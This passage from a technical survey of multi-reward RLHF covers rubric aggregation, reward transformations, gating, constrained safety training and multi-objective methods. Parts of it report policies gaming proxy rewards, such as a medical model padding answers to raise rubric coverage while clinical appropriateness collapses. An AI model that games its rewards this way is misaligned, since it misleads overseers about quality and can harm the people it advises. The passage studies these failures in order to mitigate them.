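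A related problem affects rubrics. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more likely they are to answer "Yes" than "No". It defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score for answers that meet the criterion minus the average for answers that don't. Under equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 20 counts four times as much as one with a gain of 5.

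Fan and colleagues removed this imbalance by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, but this made rankings worse. The share of answer groups that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing a criterion's score by a small gain enlarges the random error in that score, much as GDPO enlarges trivial differences in style. Fan and colleagues instead keep the imbalance but limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers, and they recalculate the limits for each group.

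Other methods adjust the normalisation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's mean and standard deviation before reinforcement learning and keeps them fixed, because these statistics fluctuate widely early in training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by weighting each reward according to how close it is to its maximum. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but notes that adding its correction to GDPO may only change the overall scale of the update.

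### Asking for a good score on every attribute

Even with well-chosen scales, a weighted sum may never favour a balanced answer. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two attributes. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 0.45, and one of the others scores at least 0.5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the same limit for whole policies. Fixed weights can reach only the convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The paper's method changes the weights during training.

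Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the scores instead. They call an answer good on an attribute if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

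$$u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If the judgements on different attributes are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues compare two answers:

| Answer | Good on first attribute | Good on second attribute | Sum of raw scores | Product of probabilities |
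|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The balanced and lopsided answers have the same total raw score, measured from the reference. With the transformed reward and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the balanced answer's probability by a factor 1.8 times as large as the one it applies to the lopsided answer.

The transformation also limits the policy's gain from raising an already high score. Raising an answer's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the answer's relative probability by about 10 with raw scores, but by only 1.01 after the transformation. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the smaller effect reduces over-optimisation.

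Developers still have to set priorities, which they do by choosing the reference scores. A low reference for helpfulness is easy to beat, so training soon shifts to improving harmlessness. The reference also has to depend on the prompt, because Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. In a test on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid without such a reference did worse than using raw scores.

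To test the combination, the researchers trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on HH-RLHF and used them to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. They compared the transformed reward with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. An answer won if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both attributes. The transformed reward did better at every distance from the starting policy. Its lead near the starting policy probably came from balancing the attributes, and its larger lead further away probably came from reduced over-optimisation. But the test measured what the method was designed to improve, and a developer who accepts an occasional bad score in exchange for higher scores elsewhere might judge differently.

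The independence assumption also fails when attributes overlap. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being good on each of two attributes, and the two judgements always agree, the chance of it being good on both is 0.8, but multiplying them gives 0.64. Splitting one quality into two nearly identical scores therefore penalizes an answer twice for the same shortfall.

### Compensation in rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures what happens to medical advice when a model can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ordinary rubrics and scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, the kind of score the training rewarded. Appropriateness is based on other physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One criterion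 is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but it lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made the answers four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by just 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did.

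Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If group $g$ has total weight $w_g$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_g w_g \prod_{j \in g} v_j}{\sum_g w_g}.$$

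In the earlier bicarbonate example, answer A recommended five times the reference dose but scored 0.40, compared with 0.45 for answer B. Suppose the three calculation criteria, worth 11 points, form one group, and the two dose criteria, worth 9, form another. Answer A meets only two of the three calculation criteria, so its score falls to 0. Answer B meets both dose criteria and stays at 0.45.

Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something harmful that the criteria don't mention, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes the groups and clauses before training, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

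The researchers compared ProRubric with several changes to the original reward, using three training runs for each:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
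| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the policy from learning much. Evaluating with a judge from another model family left the ranking nearly unchanged. The training data alone did not explain the fall in appropriateness either, because supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised it to 66.3.

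Changing only the aggregation recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to criteria missing from their rubrics. Missing criteria could still account for much of the remaining gap. A judge that read the original list and gave one overall score did as well as grouping, and the 2.3 points from the failure clauses are within the variation between runs, so the results don't single out grouping as the best solution.

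With ProRubric, the policy still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from different groups add up as before, so extra material can still raise the total, and the policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Two judges who compared these answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric disagreed about which were better.

The size of the problem depends on the subject. In a separate comparison of four subjects, ordinary weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often reward a response for mentioning something, which is easy to do. A science criterion may require a full derivation, and recovering much of the loss in science required rewriting the original criteria as well as grouping them.

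Other designs use different methods to keep high scores on some criteria from compensating for low scores on others. *MatrixReward* (2026) scores an answer by its distance from the best and worst results in its group. This method averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 when rewards were combined as a weighted average. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others, so that an answer can't earn full credit for a step whose prerequisite it missed.

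### Gates

A gate changes or withholds a reward depending on another score. Meta used one for Llama 2's chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's own tests, the helpfulness model picked the better answer 63.2% of the time when judging helpfulness, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. The safety model had a smaller lead when judging safety, at 64.5% to 62.8%.

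During PPO, only one of the two scores counted for each answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Meta rescaled the result before training. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. The tags therefore mattered, because an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could easily score above the threshold and receive its full helpfulness score.

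Switching between scores can also produce odd rankings. For an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while an answer with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05, so the less safe answer ranks higher. For tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a bare refusal gets the same reward as an equally safe answer with useful advice.

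Liu and colleagues tested a simpler gate for mathematics, paying the length reward only when the answer was correct. The 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME were:

| Length reward | Accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | Overlong answers: GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paid | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only for correct answers | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were overlong. GDPO with the gate improved both. With the gate in place, lowering the length reward's weight also steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. Ye and colleagues used a similar gate for captions, giving the language-quality reward only if a caption's length was within a set range relative to the reference caption.

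A strict gate may leave the policy with nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole rubric reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Answers A and B in the bicarbonate example each fail one of the two most heavily weighted criteria. If both criteria were essential, both answers would get zero, and comparing them would give GRPO no learning signal. In the ProRubric experiments, putting all the criteria into a single group produced identical rewards within about two thirds of the answer groups.

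### Interference during training

Even when rewards are combined sensibly, the total can rise while one of them falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They count a case when one attribute falls below its earlier peak by at least 15% of its range while another improves. They compared nine existing ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, weights that change during training and learned multipliers. Four of these combine the updates for each objective instead of the rewards.

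The paper's main test rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It comprised 30 runs, including some with the paper's own method. Interference occurred in 19 of them, and accuracy was always the attribute that fell. All but one of these runs used Qwen2.5 models. The newer Qwen3 model usually improved on all three attributes under the same training. Other tasks had similar failures. In one programming run, the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

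To check whether the extra rewards caused the decline in accuracy, Lu and Jiang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the accuracy reward alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with fixed weights. Accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak with the accuracy reward alone and 14.1 points with all three, so most of the decline came from combining them.

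Their explanation starts with a single small update. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the size of the update, the average reward for attribute $m$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is positive if answers with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that attribute. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of answer equally often. A careful answer scores 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.3 for clarity, for a total of 1.5. A short wrong answer scores 0, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 1.8. The covariance between accuracy and the total is $0.25 \times 1 \times (-0.3) = -0.075$, so accuracy falls as the total rises. Each update makes the short answer more likely.

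This accounts for some of the observed declines. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended lower than it started. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from its peak even though negative covariances were rare. The formula describes one update at a time, so it can't predict where a long run will end. Lu and Jiang also derive conditions under which training may stall at solutions that favour easy objectives. This could explain why models differ, but it is mostly theoretical.

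The proposed remedy, COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the policy's updates, and raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5 base model, the highest target raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% and reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The covariance for accuracy never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total. The accuracy gain may therefore come largely from steadily giving accuracy more weight.

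COVER works best when an attribute declines slowly enough for its weight to catch up. In a summarisation task, the policy shortened its summaries from 44 tokens to about four, and COVER neither prevented nor reversed the resulting loss of content. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested targets reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and also finished above fixed weights.

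## Treating one attribute as a limit

A weighted sum makes a developer decide how much helpfulness is worth one unit of harm. It may be easier to say how much harm is acceptable, then ask for as much helpfulness as possible within that limit. Constrained RLHF trains for this directly. A cost model gives each answer a score $c$ that rises with harm, and the policy should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau,$$

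where $\tau$ is the limit. Llama 2's gate compared each answer's safety score with a threshold, but this limit applies to the average over all answers.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with a changing weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The combined objective is the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big).$$

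Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the two models score them for helpfulness and cost.
2. The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, with the usual KL penalty.
3. If the average cost is above $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises. If it is below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example with two possible answers. In terms of costs, answer A has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and answer B has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −0.3. With a limit of 0, the policy may choose A at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model chooses it. At their KL coefficient of 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy gives:

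| $\lambda$ | Share of answer A | Average cost | Next change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 0.46 | Rises |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0 | None |
| 1.1 | 5% | −0.25 | Falls |

A developer who fixed the weight at 0.9 or 1.1 would get a very different policy from the one they wanted, and would have to retrain to correct it. The multiplier instead moves toward the right weight during training. But once it settles at 1, the policy is the same as a fixed weight of 1 would have produced. In theory, then, limiting the average makes a trade-off easier to specify and find, but doesn't make a better one available.

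### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, applied this method to language models. Its labels follow the scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset whose paper also reports an early run of this kind of training. Workers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and animal abuse, and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

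The workers agreed with one another more often when asked about helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when asked for a single overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model needs something more, because a limit of 0 means nothing if the scale has no fixed zero, and comparisons determine only differences between scores. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero. With $y_w$ now standing for the more harmful answer in a pair, and $s$ equal to +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the cost model's loss is

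$$-\log\sigma(c_w - c_l) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_w c_w) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_l c_l).$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13.

The multiplier follows the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - \tau),$$

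where $\bar c$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. At $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 1$, an average cost 2 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08, and one 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.92.

Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest policy to find prompts that still led to harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

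Human evaluators then compared the final policy with Alpaca-7B. The final policy's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged instead, the gains were 245 and 268 points. Workers marked 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final policy's. Some of the test prompts came from the same red-teaming that had supplied training prompts, so the final policy's rate could be higher on unfamiliar attacks.

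The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4. In theory, some fixed weight should match the limit, so the researchers may not have tried the best weight, or changing the weight during training may itself help.

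The method needs a lot of memory and computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025).

### Stopping each reward before it misleads

Limits can also prevent over-optimisation. A learned reward becomes misleading above some score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reach that score without exceeding it.

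They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of other automatic measures to estimate true quality. When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this estimate rose and then fell. They called the reward value where it peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values when training on both differed from their separate proxy points.

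Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the pretrained model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. If a reward goes too high, its multiplier becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down. A version that required each reward only to reach its proxy point did almost as well, although one reward drifted past its proxy point.

Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The first version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back.

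Finding the proxy points requires a trusted measure of quality, which for a real assistant would mean repeated human evaluation. To reduce the cost, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the points during a single training run, with good results. However, their experiments covered only two simple rewards and a small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a learned reward model, as a baseline.

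### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The table for answers A and B assumes that the policy reaches its optimum before $\lambda$ changes again. In practice, the policy and $\lambda$ both change a little at a time. Suppose $\lambda$ starts low and the policy mostly chooses A. The average cost is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ passes 1, the policy begins to move towards B, but it still chooses A too often, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. By the time the average cost meets the limit, $\lambda$ is well above 1, so the policy overshoots towards B. Then $\lambda$ falls, and the same thing happens in reverse.

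In the simplest version of the problem, gradient updates change $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and change $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but ordinary gradient updates circle around it. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves the pair about 0.5% further away. For constrained training, standard theory often guarantees only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the solution. But developers deploy the last policy, which could come from a bad point in the cycle.

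Li and colleagues' optimistic primal-dual method first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses these predictions in the actual updates. In their experiment, the multiplier's update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If the average cost was 3 over the limit at the last step and is 2 over it now, the multiplier rises as if the cost were only 1 over. The multiplier's rise therefore slows before the cost falls to the limit.

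They prove that the last policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$ approach the optimal pair at a steady rate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t) + (\lambda^* - \hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

For example, if $\rho$ were 0.9, the bound would halve about every seven steps. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability, and that some policy meets the limit by some margin. It also assumes exact updates and a policy that can represent any probability distribution over answers.

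A neural network can't satisfy the last two assumptions. For this case, Li and colleagues prove only that the last policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best one the network can represent, if its log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and the errors in each update stay small. The size of the neighbourhood depends on those errors and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for any particular long answer. We may therefore learn little from the theorem about how close a real language model will get to that best policy.

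In the two-answer example, the standard method kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and earned higher reward, while the standard version became less safe. But they had deliberately chosen aggressive settings, with a policy learning rate about five times the one in *Safe RLHF* and a multiplier step size 12 to 50 times as large. The test shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but not how much it helps at ordinary settings.

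### A safe average can hide unsafe answers

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce dangerous answers. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which passes a limit of 0. The safe answers offset the harmful ones, just as easy criteria in a rubric can make up for failing a critical one. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less, but they saw no straightforward way to enforce that with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead.

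In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost didn't make it safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$, so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In the example above, the average cost becomes $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$, which breaks the limit. The penalty applies only to unsafe answers, so safe ones train the policy on helpfulness alone. Since the new cost is never negative, its average never falls below the limit, and the penalty's weight can only rise until it reaches a preset maximum.

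Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. Safe RLHF's cost model judged one set of answers, and GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts:

| Model and training | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
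| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, yet the same cost model classified more than 9% of its answers as unsafe. RePO did better on every measure but didn't meet its goal of making every answer safe. A limit of this kind can't account for harm that the cost model doesn't detect, and GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

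*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) still limits the average cost but tests it more rigorously. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then tests it on prompts set aside beforehand. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is over the limit, the method returns no model. Under the proof's assumptions, including that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most a level the developer chooses, such as 10%.

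In single trials with limits of −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met the limit and Safe RLHF didn't. The guarantee doesn't cover rare but very harmful answers. With 4,000 test prompts, the policy with 1% of answers at a cost of 50 would typically have an upper bound on average cost of about −0.39 and pass a limit of 0. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of 0 doesn't necessarily separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

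Other methods focus on the worst answers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction. In the same example, the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of 9.2. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward, after the KL penalty, of the worst fraction of answers to each prompt.

RAD, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares the policy's costs with the reference model's at every percentile. Ideally, the policy's cost would be no higher at any of them. The training constraint is weaker. It adds up the improvements at percentiles where the policy is better, ignores the percentiles where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a target. With equal weights, a policy could therefore meet the target by improving typical answers a lot, even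 if its highest-cost answers got worse. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the high-cost percentiles.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters three times for each weighting. GPT-4o-mini also compared the policies with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts that played no part in training:

| Training | Safe, cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
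|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Equal weights gave no clear improvement over Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from emphasising the worst answers. The HarmBench gains are modest, and results varied by several points between runs. The policy trained by counting only the worst answers was less helpful than Safe RLHF's and had a higher average cost. The exponential weights, which still count ordinary answers a little, kept helpfulness about the same.

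## Training models that can move between trade-offs

A fixed set of weights or a limit on cost commits a policy to one trade-off, and a developer who wants a different one has to train again. Wu and colleagues, for example, needed three training runs to try three relevance weights. Multi-objective alignment is meant to offer many trade-offs without retraining for each, so that a user could get shorter or more cautious answers by changing a setting.

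One policy dominates another if its average reward is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of four policies are (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 2). The first three are on the front. The fourth isn't, because the second is equally harmless and more helpful. Nobody can compute the true front for a language model, so researchers compare the points that different methods reach.

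### One model per trade-off

The most direct method is to choose a list of weightings for the attribute rewards and use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy on each weighted sum. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two attributes require 11 runs, three require 66 and four require 286. Each policy takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but the developer has to train and store all of them.

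Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper by extending DPO to weighted sums. Suppose the weights are $w_1$ for helpfulness, $r_1$, and $w_2$ for harmlessness, $r_2$. With $q(y)$ again as the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, the optimal policy satisfies

$$w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) = \beta \log q(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

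Solving for $r_1$ and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$, as in DPO, and leaves

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\big[\log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)\big] - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The method, MODPO, trains the policy only on helpfulness comparisons. A harmlessness reward model trained beforehand supplies the last term, called the margin. The first term is zero at the start of training. With equal weights, if the more helpful answer is 2 points less harmless than the other, the loss is then 0.13 and the pair barely changes the policy. If that answer is 2 points more harmless, the loss is 2.13 and the pair has a strong effect. The length correction for DPO works in the same way.

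On a safety task, one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. On long answers to questions, MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0. In a test with simulated labels, MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's. MODPO usually did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy that samples its own answers easily produces refusals during training. MODPO needs a separate model for every weighting, although all of them can share one harmlessness reward model.

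### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one policy per reward instead of one per weighting. All the policies start from the same fine-tuned model. To serve a particular trade-off, the developer averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

If a parameter is 2.0 in the helpfulness policy and 1.0 in the harmlessness policy, a 70–30 average sets it to 1.7. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original policy.

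Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Policies fine-tuned from a shared starting point stay close together, and their rewards tend to change smoothly along the line between them. A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows why averaging can help in this case. Suppose the two rewards are $-\theta^2$ and $-(\theta-1)^2$. Policies trained on each reward alone settle at 0 and 1 and score (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so each averages −0.5 across the two rewards. Their midpoint scores −0.25 on both, which is the best possible result when the rewards are weighted equally.

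The best average doesn't always match the requested reward weights. If the second reward were four times as steep, the best parameter for equal weights would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The developer can find the best average by testing several, which requires no more training. In an image-captioning test, averaging with the requested weights came close to the best result.

These arguments are exact only for simple reward curves, so the evidence for real networks comes from experiments. Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write summaries, with one reward mainly for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Averaging two policies took much less training than separate runs at many weightings and gave similar areas, 0.367 versus 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 versus 1.186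 on Reddit posts.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to opposing preferences in *Personalized Soups*. A user could ask for answers at the level of a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. These choices give eight combinations, but the researchers trained only six policies, one per preference, and averaged the three that a user wanted. Adding sassy and sarcastic styles doubled the combinations to 16 but required only two more policies.

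### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow a requested trade-off, as SteerLM does with attribute grades. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used scores from reward models instead and worked in three stages:

1. They scored existing answers on each attribute, added the scores to the prompts and fine-tuned the model to write each answer from its prompt and scores.
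2. The model wrote new answers for high requested scores, which are rare in ordinary data. The researchers discarded answers that fell below a threshold on every attribute, then fine-tuned the model on the rest.
3. When someone uses the model, a formula converts their weights into scores to request.

With two attributes, the formula sets the requested score to the maximum for any attribute with a weight of at least 0.5. For a lower weight $w$, the requested score is $2w$ of the way from the minimum to the maximum. For example, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the requested scores are the maximum for helpfulness and 40% of the way up for harmlessness. In the original tests, this approach reached better fronts than parameter averaging or separate runs, and it used about 10% of the GPU hours of separate runs.

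A requested combination of scores may be impossible. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. In its method, Directional Preference Alignment, the user specifies a direction instead of target scores. The direction is written in the prompt as a set of weights, one for each attribute, whose squares add up to 1. A negative weight means that the user wants less of that attribute.

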